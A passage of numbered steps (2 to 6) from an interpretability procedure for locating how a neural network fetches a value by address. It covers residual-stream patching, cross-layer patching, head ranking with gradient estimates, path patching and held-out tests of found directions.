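2. Patch the residual stream between runs that differ only in the addressed bit, then between runs that differ only in the address. If the pointer never reaches the readout position before the value does, the proposed lookup there is wrong.
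3. Cross-patch the readout position at every layer. The fetch lies between the last layer where the host uses the donor's address on its own memory and the first where it returns the donor's bit. Then change the address after the attention step to see whether an MLP still has to make the selection.
4. Rank the heads in those layers with a gradient estimate, and test the leading ones with exact patches, both individually and in groups. Include every head that the attention maps suggested, even if its estimate is low, because saturated attention may have hidden it.
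5. Use path patching to check how the remaining heads connect, such as whether an early head acts through a later head's query.
6. Search for directions within a vector only after locating the vector itself. Test them on addresses that the search did not use, compare each patched run with the matching natural run, and repeat the search for an algorithm that the model can't plausibly be using.
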